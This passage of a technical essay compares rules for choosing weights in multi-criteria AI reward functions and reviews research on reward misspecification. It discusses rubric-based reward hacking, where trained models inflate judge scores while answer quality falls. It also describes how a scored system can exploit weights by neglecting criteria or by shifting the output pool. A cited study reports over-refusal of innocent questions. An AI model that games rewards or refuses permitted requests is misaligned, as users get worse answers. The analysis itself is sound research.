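| Centroid | (0.611, 0.194, 0.194) | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.52 | X |
| Analytic centre | (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.52 | X |
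| Chebyshev centre | (0.577, 0.211, 0.211) | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 | X |

When clarity and caution have equal weight, X ranks first as long as correctness has a weight above about 0.53. All three centres meet that condition, though the Chebyshev centre barely does. Their agreement doesn't make X the right answer, because if people's true weighting were (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), all three would pick the wrong output and the aggressive rule would pick the right one by luck.

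Lowering every correctness score by 0.2 doesn't move any of the centres, because they depend only on the gaps between the compared outputs' scores, but changing the size of those gaps can. If the judge halved every clarity score, the centroid would shift to weights equivalent to (0.64, 0.15, 0.21) on the original scale. X would still rank first, but such a change could alter which output ranks first in a closer comparison.

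The analytic centre also depends on how the developer writes the conditions. According to *Selection of a representative value function in robust multiple criteria ranking*, each preference and each basic condition on the value functions contributes one factor to the product. A repeated comparison therefore counts again. If ten people prefer P to Q and one prefers P to R, the compatible set stays the same, but the analytic centre moves to about (0.89, 0.04, 0.07).

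That may be reasonable if people make mistakes, since ten people who agree are better evidence of a clear difference than one. It's less reasonable if the dataset contains ten copies of one person's judgment. The centroid and the Chebyshev centre ignore repeats in either case.

Even a condition that rules nothing out affects the analytic centre. In the example, correctness can't have a weight below one third, so requiring its weight to be non-negative is redundant. Adding a factor for that requirement still moves the analytic centre to about (0.706, 0.147, 0.147).

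### Tests on simulated preferences

*Selection of a representative sorting model in a preference disaggregation setting* (Wójcik, Kadziński and Ciomek, 2022) tested these rules against one another on sorting problems. In these problems, a person assigns a few items to ordered classes such as poor, fair and good, and a procedure classifies the rest. The procedure looks for a value function and class thresholds that reproduce the person's labels. As with comparisons, infinitely many combinations usually fit.

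The value functions are more flexible than a weighted sum. Each criterion has its own curve, made of up to five straight pieces, so an improvement from 2 to 4 can be worth more or less than one from 6 to 8. When every curve is a single straight line, the value function is an ordinary weighted sum.

Wójcik and colleagues explicitly took the benevolent and aggressive rules from efficiency analysis. Branke and colleagues had proposed in 2015 to choose the value function with the highest total score, and Wójcik and colleagues added the aggressive counterpart. Their versions of both rules sum over the labelled items only. They compared the two rules with 14 other procedures, including all three centres, a largest-margin rule, and several rules that follow the most common classification among the compatible models.

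In each problem, a randomly generated value function simulated a person who never made a mistake. The problems had two to five classes, three to nine criteria and three to ten labelled items per class. There were 100 problems for every combination of settings, or 19,200 in all. Each problem also had ten unlabelled items per class, and a procedure's accuracy was the share of these that it put in the same class as the simulated person did.

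The table gives mean accuracy in percent for seven of the procedures. "Largest smallest step" maximizes the smallest rise in value along any piece of any curve. For straight-line value functions, this is the same as maximizing the smallest weight.

| Rule | All problems | Straight lines only | 3 criteria | 9 criteria | 3 labels per class | 10 labels per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytic centre | 83.1 | 87.0 | 87.9 | 79.0 | 77.1 | 87.9 |
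| Centroid | 81.3 | 86.7 | 87.1 | 76.5 | 74.6 | 86.7 |
| Chebyshev centre | 81.0 | 85.3 | 86.2 | 76.5 | 74.2 | 86.4 |
| Largest margin | 79.0 | 84.5 | 85.0 | 73.8 | 70.7 | 85.5 |
| Largest smallest step | 74.8 | 78.7 | 79.9 | 70.9 | 67.0 | 81.5 |
| Benevolent | 67.8 | 73.3 | 77.5 | 60.0 | 58.8 | 76.0 |
| Aggressive | 67.5 | 72.6 | 77.0 | 60.2 | 58.6 | 75.5 |

The analytic centre did best and the benevolent and aggressive rules did worst, both overall and for every number of classes, criteria, curve pieces and labels. The results for straight lines matter most for weighted scores. With straight lines, the analytic centre and the centroid were almost level, and both were more than 13 points ahead of the benevolent rule. The rule most similar to the neutral rule, which makes the smallest weight as large as possible, scored 78.7%, between those two and the benevolent rule.

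Every procedure became less accurate as criteria were added, but the benevolent and aggressive rules lost the most accuracy. The analytic centre's lead over the benevolent rule grew from 10 points with three criteria to 19 with nine. A reward with many criteria has a larger compatible set, whose extreme weightings can lie further from what the person wants. EcomWriteBench fits weights for 37 abilities, many more criteria than any problem in this test.

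Extra labels helped every procedure and narrowed the gap between them. The analytic centre with three labels per class was slightly more accurate than the benevolent rule with ten. So, at least in these simulations, using a better rule for choosing among compatible models improved accuracy more than collecting over three times as many labels.

The benevolent and aggressive rules also estimated the scores themselves much less accurately than the analytic centre did. On a scale from 0 to 1, their estimates for the unlabelled items differed from the simulated person's overall scores by 0.24 on average, compared with 0.05 for the analytic centre. Such errors don't necessarily make a ranking wrong, but they can matter in training.

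Wójcik and colleagues consider the two rules' poor results understandable, because a high or low total has nothing to do with how people classify items. The rules still beat random guessing, which would be right 50% of the time with two classes and 20% with five. The accuracy they do achieve comes from reproducing the labels, which every procedure in the test does.

### Thirty European cities

Wójcik and colleagues illustrate the procedures with 30 European cities, which they sorted into three classes by environmental performance. The criteria were carbon dioxide emissions, energy use, water management, and waste and land use. They used another random value function in place of a person to label nine cities, which left the classes of the other 21 to predict.

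The benevolent rule put more than 99.99% of the weight on water management, which had a weight of only 0.38 in the simulated person's own value function. It classified 16 of the 21 cities correctly and put Paris, Madrid, Vilnius, Prague and Tallinn one class too high. The two class thresholds were 0.999985 and 0.999988, so the model separated the classes by differences in the sixth decimal place.

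The aggressive rule ignored emissions and water management and split the weight between energy use (0.61) and waste and land use (0.39). It also gave no value to scores of 5 or less out of 10, which pushed the totals down. It put 17 cities in the right class. Wójcik and colleagues write that all its errors were downward, but their table of results shows Athens, Bratislava and Tallinn one class too low and Lisbon one class too high.

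The exception makes sense because the thresholds move with the scores. The aggressive rule lowered both, so a city's class depended on whether its score fell by more or less than the threshold did. The errors therefore tend to go in one direction in this example, but the rule doesn't guarantee it.

The analytic centre made one mistake, placing Paris too high, and the centroid made two. But another procedure also made only one mistake, even though it based almost every score on waste and land use alone. A one-sided weighting can do well by chance on a single problem with 21 test items, so the 19,200 simulated problems are much better evidence.

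### How much the simulated people matter

Random value functions tend to favour rules that choose central weightings. If every weighting of three criteria is equally likely, only 3% of them give any criterion a weight above 0.9. With nine criteria, about one weighting in 11 million does. The benevolent and aggressive rules often pick such a weighting, and few simulated people would agree with it.

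However, the test wasn't simply set up to favour the middle. Wójcik and colleagues also measured how many of the compatible models agreed with each procedure's classifications. Agreement averaged 89.8% for the procedure that gives each item its most common classification among those models. If the simulated people had been evenly spread over the compatible models, that procedure should also have been about 89.8% accurate, and no other could be expected to do better. Its actual accuracy was 81.2%, below the analytic centre's 83.1%, so the simulated people must not have been evenly spread.

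This weakens the suspicion that the experiment's design guaranteed the central rules would win, but it also means their exact order depends on how the researchers generated the simulated people. Kamiński (2025) makes a similar criticism in *Recenzja rozprawy doktorskiej Michała Wójcika*, an official review of the doctoral dissertation that includes this work. Kamiński found no fault with the choice of methods or their implementation but considered the conclusions too strong. The conclusions hold under the assumptions of the experiments, such as the distribution of the simulated parameters, and are not theorems.

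Real raters might well be less balanced than the simulated ones. People who judge answers to a mathematics problem may care almost only about correctness. Their true weighting would then be close to (1, 0, 0), and a central rule would give too much weight to clarity and caution. But this would be little reason to prefer the benevolent rule. It picks (1, 0, 0) in the running example because the pool has high marks for correctness, and with a stricter judge it would pick equal weights for the same raters. The pool's average marks are not a reliable guide to which extreme weighting is right.

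The simulated people were also perfectly consistent, and their value functions had the same form as those the procedures fitted. Wójcik and colleagues name inconsistent preferences as a subject for future research. Human data rarely satisfy either condition, and even EcomWriteBench's fitted weights failed to reproduce some of the comparisons used to fit them.

Sorting also differs from ranking AI outputs. *Review and experimental comparison of ranking and choice procedures* (2022), a related study from the same university, starts from pairwise comparisons, which are closer to what reward models learn from, and compares 35 approaches on seven measures. Counting how often each option takes the top ranks across the compatible value functions was useful for choosing a single best option. For complete rankings, procedures that emphasise the most frequent relations or positions performed best.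 In the running example, X takes first place under more than half of the compatible weightings, so counting top ranks would select X, as the three centres do.

These results support using the whole compatible set, but not one particular way of using it. In *Scoring from Pairwise Winning Indices*, Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco (2021) simulated people who ranked options by a hidden value function. They proposed a rule under which one option's lead over another grows with the share of compatible functions that favour the first. They compared this rule with 14 other ways of summarising those shares, and no method was best for every number of options and criteria. The difference between their rule and the best method in each setting was not statistically significant. If that pattern is general, a developer who has ruled out extreme weightings may gain little from choosing carefully among these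 methods.

A developer can also keep several value functions. In *Supporting the robust ordinal regression approach to multiple criteria decision aiding* (Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco, 2021), an analyst made three comparisons among ten countries rated on democracy. Three value functions were enough to include, between them, both possible orders of every pair that the comparisons left unsettled.

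Comparative tests like these are less common than the number of available procedures would suggest. Wójcik (2024) says in *Experimental analysis of the properties of models and decision support methods* that most publications introducing a procedure apply it but don't compare it with competing methods.

None of the simulations used AI outputs. The case for applying their results to reward models rests on preference modelling and on worked examples like X, Y and Z, not on an experiment with a trained reward model. An especially important difference is that Wójcik and colleagues drew their test items at random, before any procedure had scored them, whereas best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning select outputs because they score highly. These methods can therefore concentrate on exactly the outputs that the chosen weighting scores too highly.

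## What happens when the chosen weights are wrong

### Four faults in a reward

Researchers call a mismatch between the reward and what people want "reward misspecification". In a reward built from weighted criteria, it can take at least four forms: the right criteria with the wrong weights, a missing criterion, a wrong formula, and labels that contradict each other. A better rule for choosing among equally fitting weightings can reduce the harm from wrong weights, but not from the other three.

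Suppose people's true weighting is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the developer uses (1, 0, 0). Both weightings are in the compatible set, so another rule could have picked the true one or one close to it.

Changing the weights cannot make up for a missing criterion. If people also care about brevity but nobody scores it, two outputs with the same scores for correctness, clarity and caution will tie under every weighting, even if one is ten times as long.

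The formula can be wrong even when the criteria are complete. Suppose people use the weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) but reject any output that scores below 0.3 on caution. P, Q and R all score at least 0.5 on caution, so this rule doesn't change the recorded comparisons. These people would reject an output with scores of 1, 1 and 0.2, but it beats Y under every compatible weighting.

Contradictory labels can make all the best-fitting weights wrong, before a developer chooses among them. If ten people prefer P to Q and ten prefer Q to P, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives the two outputs equal scores, which requires equal weights on correctness and clarity. None of the twenty people is indifferent between P and Q, so no rule for choosing among the best fits can recover either group's values. A developer can also misread consistent labels by making a wrong assumption about how people choose. Skalse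 and Abate cite experiments in which such assumptions led to large errors in the inferred reward, and more accurate assumptions reduced the errors.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine faulty rewards in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and a video game. Wrong weights lowered the true reward in one of four cases. Rewards that replaced or left out a criterion, or measured it in only part of the environment, lowered it in four of five. In one traffic simulation, the reward used average speed instead of average commuting time. Larger models learned to stop a car from joining the motorway, which kept the other traffic fast but left the car's passengers stuck.

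Nine hand-built cases can't show how harmful each fault usually is. Longer training in the video game also made a second misweighted reward harmful, so wrong weights that do no damage at first can still do damage later.

### Changing the formula

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that a weighted sum lets a response that misses a critical criterion make up the lost reward by meeting easier ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training AI agents, describes a reward with one term for correctness and four for good working habits, such as avoiding redundant steps. This reward produced better behaviour than rewarding correctness alone, but the habits were often easier to learn than getting the answer right, so a model could earn reward for the habits while neglecting correctness.

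Developers can change the formula so that a response can't make up for failing essential criteria by scoring well on others. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), a response gets no reward for its content if it scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or if it only partly meets two or more of them. Other criteria count only after a response passes this test.

Stricter formulas don't always work better, though. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to follow instructions such as starting the response with a verb, two at a time. One version of the reward gave half a point for each instruction, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, half points could lead the model to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. When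 the two were about equally easy, either reward tended to work. An all-or-nothing reward needs the model to succeed occasionally from the start, because otherwise there is nothing to reinforce.

### Why the benevolent and aggressive rules pick extremes

Every compatible weighting is a mixture of the corners of the compatible set. If the corners are $c_1, c_2, \dots$, any weighting $w$ in the set can be written as $\sum_k \lambda_k c_k$, where the shares $\lambda_k$ are non-negative and add up to 1. The total score $T$ that the benevolent rule maximises is linear in the weights, so

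$$T(w) = \sum_k \lambda_k T(c_k) \le \max_k T(c_k)$$

No weighting inside the set can therefore beat the best corner. The same argument with the sign reversed covers the aggressive rule.

With $n$ criteria, at least $n-1$ of the conditions on the weights hold with equality at a corner. Each equality means that either a criterion has zero weight or the preferred output in some comparison only ties with the rejected one. For example, the weighting (1, 0, 0) gives two criteria zero weight, and equal weights make P tie with both Q and R.

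This gets worse with more criteria. If $m$ comparisons end in ties at a corner, at least $n-1-m$ of the $n$ criteria have no weight there. For a reward with 37 criteria, like the one in EcomWriteBench, at least 26 criteria would have no weight at a corner with ten tied comparisons.

If people value every criterion at least a little and actually prefer P to Q and R, their true weighting satisfies all the conditions with some margin. It therefore lies inside the compatible set, not at a corner, so no corner can be exactly right. A central weighting will rarely be exactly right either, so the choice between them depends on how far each can be from the true weighting and how much that error worsens the ranking.

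### A bound on regret

Regret is the value lost by a choice, compared with the best choice under the true weighting. Let $\hat{w}$ be the chosen weighting and $w^*$ the true one, and let $\hat{x}$ and $x^*$ be the outputs that rank first under each. Then

$$\text{regret} = w^* \cdot x^* - w^* \cdot \hat{x} = w^* \cdot (x^* - \hat{x})$$

Since $\hat{x}$ ranks first under $\hat{w}$, the quantity $\hat{w} \cdot (x^* - \hat{x})$ is zero or negative. Subtracting it can't make the right-hand side smaller, so

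$$\text{regret} \le (w^* - \hat{w}) \cdot (x^* - \hat{x}) \le \Big(\sum_i |w^*_i - \hat{w}_i|\Big) \times \max_i |x^*_i - \hat{x}_i|$$

Regret is therefore at most the summed error in the weights times the largest difference between the two outputs on any criterion.

For example, suppose the true weighting is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the developer ranks X, Y and Z with (1, 0, 0). X ranks first, but under the true weighting it is worth 0.55 and Y is worth 0.60, so the regret is 0.05. The weight errors add up to 1, and the largest gap between X and Y is 0.7, on clarity. Multiplying these gives a bound of 0.7, which is far above the actual regret because it is calculated as if every weight error fell on the criterion with the largest gap.

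The centroid also ranks X first and has the same regret of 0.05, although its bound is only 0.16. With few candidates, a much better weighting can still return the same output.

The bound is more useful for comparing weightings before the developer knows the candidates or the true weighting. The summed weight error can reach 4/3 for both (1, 0, 0) and equal weights, but only 7/9 for the centroid. The bound also implies that wrong weights do little harm when the candidates are similar on every criterion, as may be the case in best-of-N sampling over a few similar answers. Training is riskier because the system can move towards outputs that differ greatly from anything people compared.

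### When the system optimises the score

Suppose a system is scored on three criteria and can produce any output whose squared scores add up to at most 1. It could score 1 on correctness and 0 on the other two, or about 0.58 on all three. The higher it scores on one criterion, the more its other scores must fall for each further gain.

Under the chosen weighting, its best output has scores in proportion to the weights:

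$$\hat{x} = \frac{\hat{w}}{\lVert\hat{w}\rVert}$$

where $\lVert\hat{w}\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The true value of this output is $w^* \cdot \hat{w} / \lVert\hat{w}\rVert$, which equals $\lVert w^* \rVert \cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two weightings. The best possible value is $\lVert w^* \rVert$, so

$$\text{relative loss} = 1 - \cos\theta$$

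The table gives this loss for a true weighting at each corner of the compatible set. The worst case is always at a corner, because the weightings within a given angle of $\hat{w}$ form a convex cone, and if that cone contains all the corners, it also contains every weighting between them.

| Chosen weighting | True (1, 0, 0) | True (1/2, 1/2, 0) | True (1/2, 0, 1/2) | True (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | Worst loss |
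|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0% | 29% | 29% | 42% | 42% |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 42% | 18% | 18% | 0% | 42% |
| Centroid | 9% | 15% | 15% | 14% | 15% |

The centroid also does better on average. If the true weighting is equally likely to be anywhere in the set, the average losses are about 14% for (1, 0, 0), 17% for equal weights and 5% for the centroid. If the true weighting is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the losses are 19%, 6% and 2.5%. In both cases, a system that optimises its score loses much more with (1, 0, 0) than with the centroid, even though the two weightings pick the same output from X, Y and Z.

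These percentages depend on how the criteria trade off. If the scores, rather than their squares, had to add up to at most 1, the best output would put everything into the criterion with the highest weight. Apart from ties, that criterion is correctness under every compatible weighting, so (1, 0, 0) and the centroid would both lose nothing. Under equal weights, all outputs whose scores add up to 1 would tie, so the chosen output could score zero on correctness.

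If every score could reach 1 at once, any weighting without zeros would lead to a perfect output. Under (1, 0, 0), improving clarity or caution would not raise the weighted score, so the output could lose up to two thirds of the value. The centroid does well under all three kinds of limit, but each extreme weighting does badly under at least one.

### Criteria with no weight

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a robot whose reward depends on only some of the attributes of the world that people care about, and whose limited resources prevent it from improving everything. They prove that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the reward ends at its lowest possible value. If one didn't, the robot could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise its reward.

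Giving a criterion zero weight has the same effect as not measuring it. The benevolent rule picks (1, 0, 0), so it turns a problem of wrong weights into one of missing criteria, even though the developer has scores for clarity and caution.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. People value the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the reward covers only revenue and engagement and no attribute can fall below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two. The total falls to 14.1. This is a 29% loss, the same as the cosine formula gives.

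In one example, whichever two attributes the reward includes, the true total rises at first, then levels off and falls below its starting value.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the harm can be unlimited. The proof requires, roughly, that changing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad for people, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall very low. Scoring each criterion between 0 and 1 limits the measured loss, but the real harm from an answer may have no limit. For example, a slightly careless answer and a lethal one could both get a caution score of zero.

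The angle between the reward being optimised and the true reward also matters when an agent acts over many steps. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) represents each way of behaving by how often the agent takes each action in each situation, so the total reward for a behaviour is a weighted sum of these frequencies. The possible behaviours form a shape with flat faces. Optimisation first moves in the direction of the reward being optimised, but when it reaches a face, it has to move along that face. This new direction can lower the true reward even though the original direction raised it. This is less likely when the angle between the two rewards is small.

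The experiments used small simulated environments, with randomly generated true rewards and imperfect versions at various distances from them. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation of the imperfect version became stronger. Stopping early could prevent every such fall, given an upper limit on the angle between the two rewards, but it reduced the reward by 10% to 44% on average, depending on the environment.

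### Low error in the data, high regret after training

A reward can fit preference data well and still lead to bad results once a system optimises it. The weighting (1, 0, 0), for example, reproduces every recorded comparison, but optimising it can lose 42% of the achievable value.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a reward as a mixture of two parts:

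$$r = \alpha q + (1 - \alpha)s$$

Here $q$ is how acceptable an output is, $s$ is a feature that earned reward in the preference data but isn't tied to acceptability in use, and $\alpha$ is the share of the reward that tracks $q$. Optimisation favours outputs with a high reward $r$, including those whose reward is high because of $s$. The paper gives an example in which the reward looks predictive during training, but optimising it lowers the share of acceptable outputs. The true and faulty rewards were also strongly correlated in most cases in Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's simulations.

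Suppose a reward scores 999 of every 1,000 outputs from a model correctly but gives a perfect score to the remaining one, which is worthless. The average error is tiny, but a developer who draws 1,000 outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one has a 63% chance of drawing at least one of these worthless outputs. The developer will then keep it unless another output also has a perfect score.

Gradual training can be less sensitive to such errors. Shang and colleagues prove, for a simplified language model, that wrong rewards on sufficiently unlikely outputs have almost no effect over a fixed amount of training, but the outputs must be much rarer if training lasts longer. A reward can therefore be safe for a short training run but unsafe for best-of-N sampling with a very large N.

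Shang and colleagues also find that some errors help. In one of their experiments, the best output was worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. When the mediocre output was more likely at the start, training on the true reward led the system to concentrate on that output and stall. When the mediocre output was wrongly scored −1, training moved directly towards the best one. The regret bound doesn't cover such effects, because it compares only the final choices, not how the system reaches them.

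### Training language models on imperfect rewards

Several recent studies measure what happens to language models when criteria are missing or badly weighted, but none used the benevolent or aggressive rule to choose the weights.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on medical questions, using a strong judge model to apply the rubrics. Three leading models then compared the trained model's answers with the original's. They chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but the original's on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without them. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

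About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% depended on checking that a claim was true or that something unwanted was absent. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest reweighting these categories as a next step. That might help, but no set of weights can penalise a fault the rubric doesn't cover. The researchers also caution that their analysis doesn't prove the imbalance caused the decline, and that all the judges were language models.

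Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, sorted the rubric items for chat answers into five groups, including factual reliability and communication style. As training went on, the total score kept rising while conciseness scores fell. The groups that improved had much more weight in the rubrics than those that stagnated or declined. They also tested new weights and an additional source of reward.

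Their results table for Arena-Hard, a test of chat quality, includes several ways of combining the scores. The figures below are averages over the last third of training, when models trained on rubrics tend to get worse. The untrained model scored 61.8.

| Reward used in training | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| Original rubric weights | 67.4 |
| Equal weights on the five groups | 64.8 |
| Equal weights after putting the groups on a common scale | 72.5 |
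| A general preference reward model alone | 77.1 |
| Rubric groups plus what the preference model adds to them | 79.6 |

Plain equal weights did worse than the original uneven ones, because groups with a wide range of scores dominated the average. Putting each group's scores on a common scale before averaging solved this.

The preference model helped more than reweighting did. This fits the idea that missing criteria were the larger problem, although the preference model may just have been better at judging the kind of quality Arena-Hard measures.

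Very uneven weights have caused other failures. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), models trained mostly for harmlessness refused innocent questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The reward model used in training rewarded these refusals, while a separate one penalised them. Both helpfulness and harmlessness got worse at this extreme, as measured by the separate reward models. An extreme weighting therefore relies heavily on one criterion's scores being right, and if those scores are wrong, it may not improve even that criterion. The problem didn't arise on a second dataset, where the prompts were harmful and refusing was correct.

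In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained with weights in the ratio 3:1:1 went from mostly following the required rules to mostly breaking them. The suggested explanation is that the candidates were already similar on the dominant criterion, so their rewards differed too little to guide training. The uneven weights failed completely with a Llama model but partly steered a Qwen model, so the effect depends on the model as well as the weights.

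A reward model's accuracy doesn't reliably predict how well training will go. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, using another reward model as the stand-in for true quality. The rank correlation between accuracy and improvement in true quality stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced similarly good language models, but results dropped significantly when the reward model and the language model had different starting points. The losses in the cosine example are therefore best read as what a system would lose if it fully optimised the reward, which real training often doesn't do.

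### When the level of the scores matters

Some training methods ignore the overall level of the scores, as ranking does. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Xia and colleagues used, the developer samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. So adding the same amount to every score, or doubling every score, has practically no effect.

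The level of the scores does matter when they are compared with a fixed threshold. Suppose a company releases a system only if its outputs average at least 0.6, and X, Y and Z are the test outputs. Their average is 0.63 under the benevolent weighting, 0.52 under the aggressive one and 0.55 under (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). A company that used the benevolent rule would release the system, even though it passes only if correctness has a weight of at least 0.8, which is true of 12% of the compatible set.

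Lazzati and Metelli similarly define a separate loss for each use of a reward. If the reward guides behaviour, the loss is the resulting behaviour's shortfall in value. If the developer wants to know how strongly people prefer one option to another, the loss is the error in the difference between the two options' scores, even when the scores rank the options correctly.

The developer can use the two rules to check whether a release decision depends on the weights. The benevolent and aggressive averages are the highest and lowest that the comparisons allow. If both were above 0.6, the developer could release the system without settling the weights, and if both were below, no compatible weighting would justify release. Here they fall on either side of 0.6, so the developer needs more comparisons or a reason to favour some weightings over others.

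### When an extreme weighting is right

A developer who already knows which criterion dominates has good reason to choose an extreme weighting. *CAREAgent* (2026), which trains a model to produce clinical orders, divides the reward between format, reasoning and the answer. Weights in the ratio 1:3:6 beat equal weights by 1.0 to 4.0 points on three datasets. They also beat 1:6:3, which favours reasoning. In *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026), halving the weight on accuracy in the first stage of training cut average performance sharply, to 13.1%.

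In both cases, the researchers knew before choosing the weights that the final answer was what mattered. Even so, the best weighting in *CAREAgent* gave 40% to the other two criteria.

In the cosine example, suppose the developer knows that correctness deserves at least 0.8 of the weight. The worst loss for (1, 0, 0) then falls from 42% to 3%, compared with 1.7% for the centroid of the smaller set. The difference is slight, and a developer who uses (1, 0, 0) doesn't have to score clarity or caution. But it is the developer's knowledge about correctness that justifies this choice, and the benevolent rule would pick (1, 0, 0) only if the pool happened to score well on correctness.

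Leaving out minor criteria is also safer when optimisation is light. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small increases in a reward also make people better off if the reward covers the attributes that people currently value most, relative to the resources needed to improve them. The proof assumes that the AI system doesn't waste resources, and the guarantee fails once the system moves far from the starting point.

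Another good reason is that one kind of error does much more harm than the other. If careless answers are especially dangerous, a developer might choose (1/2, 0, 1/2), which gives caution as much weight as the comparisons allow. This weighting is a corner of the compatible set and ranks Z first, but neither the benevolent nor the aggressive rule picks it for X, Y and Z.

Whether to release a single answer also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose an answer is good enough if its true score is at least 0.5, and every compatible weighting is equally likely to be the true one. Y reaches 0.5 unless caution has more than four times the weight of clarity, so its chance of being good enough is 5/6, or 83%. If wrongly releasing an answer is as bad as wrongly withholding it, the developer should release Y. But if wrongly releasing it is nine times as bad, the developer needs to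 be at least 90% sure that the answer is good enough, and so should withhold Y.

As that ratio grows, the developer should rely more on the lowest score that any compatible weighting gives the answer. For Y this is 0.45, at (1/2, 0, 1/2). The aggressive rule minimises the pool's total rather than Y's own score, so it picks equal weights, which give Y 0.60. It would therefore release an answer that a very cautious developer should withhold.

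## How a ranked system can exploit each rule

A ranked system is an AI system whose outputs the developer scores. If it optimises its score under the wrong weights, it loses value even when it has no influence over the scoring, and the harm can be greater when its outputs also affect the weights. It can raise its score without giving people more of what they want by fitting its outputs to the weights, adding outputs that make the rule pick different weights, or influencing which outputs people compare. The system doesn't need to plan any of this. Training makes high-scoring outputs more common whatever the reason for the high score, so a system can come to exploit a rule that nobody described to it.

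### Fitting outputs to the weights

The benevolent rule picks (1, 0, 0) for the pool of X, Y and Z. Under those weights, an output with scores of 0.9, 0 and 0 ties with X, which scores 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2. The system can neglect clarity and caution without lowering its score. If dropping all caution raised an answer's correctness score by even 0.01, training would favour the change.

The other rules penalize a system for neglecting a value, but sometimes only slightly. The table shows how much extra correctness makes up for losing 0.3 in caution.

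| Rule | Weighting | Extra correctness needed |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolent, over the pool | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Analytic centre | (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) | 0.08 |
| Centroid | (0.611, 0.194, 0.194) | 0.10 |
| Chebyshev centre | (0.577, 0.211, 0.211) | 0.11 |
| Aggressive, over the pool | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.30 |

If people's true weighting is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the trade should require 0.12, so the central rules are close and the aggressive rule requires too much. Under equal weights, the system can make the opposite trade, giving up 0.3 in correctness for slightly more than 0.3 in caution. This raises its score but lowers the output's value under people's true weighting by about 0.09.

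Under a central rule, a system always loses some score here if it neglects a criterion, because every weight is positive inside the compatible set. But when there are many criteria, the loss from neglecting a typical one is small. In a reward with 37 criteria, like the one in EcomWriteBench, the average weight is below 3%.

Mahmoud and colleagues observed something similar in the medical training run where rubric scores improved but overall quality declined. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried most of the weight, and the share of these that were met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. The share fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%, for criteria that check whether claims are true or unwanted content is absent. This is a correlation, but it is what one would expect if the system focused on the criteria that carried the most weight.

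A positive weight on a criterion also rewards tricks that raise its mark without improving the answer. If a trick raises the judge's mark on criterion $i$ by $\delta_i$, the score rises by $w_i\delta_i$. An inflated clarity mark doesn't affect the score under (1, 0, 0), but it raises the score under the centroid. So if a program can check correctness while a fallible judge model marks the other two criteria, the extreme weighting is harder to exploit in this way. But it also lets the system ignore those two criteria, so a developer has to decide which problem is worse.

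Judges are often easy to fool. Mahmoud and colleagues used three stronger models to check criteria that the training judge had newly credited a system with meeting. With a weak judge, all three models rejected 39% of these new credits early in medical training and 65% later. With a strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting an answer that met only part of a requirement. A better judge therefore reduces the problem but costs more to run on every output.

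In practice it is hard to tell a real improvement from an exploited bias, because nobody knows the true quality of each answer. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding a known bias. They trained a small Qwen model with a judge that gave a bonus for a chosen superficial feature, and they also tracked the score without the bonus. In six of eight combinations of feature and task, the score with the bonus kept rising while the score without it stalled or fell. In the worst case, the trained model scored 36.1 on HealthBench, down from 42.8 before training. Training without the bonus raised the score to 47.4.

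Exploitation began anywhere between step 68 and step 478. It tended to begin earlier for features that appeared more often in good answers at the start of training, perhaps because training reinforced those features along with the good answers. If so, a criterion can match people's judgments well at first and still be among the first to fail.

### Changing the pool

The benevolent and aggressive rules compute their weights from the pool, so adding an output can change the winner even if the new output never wins. Suppose somebody adds an output D to X, Y and Z, with scores of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.3. It is no better than Y on any criterion. (It is unrelated to the weak unit D in the four-unit example, though that unit also changed the order of stronger ones.) The pool's total score becomes

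$$2.2w_1 + 2.3w_2 + 1.7w_3$$

This is 2.2 at (1, 0, 0) and 2.25 at (1/2, 1/2, 0), so the benevolent rule switches to (1/2, 1/2, 0). X drops to 0.55 and Y wins with 0.70.

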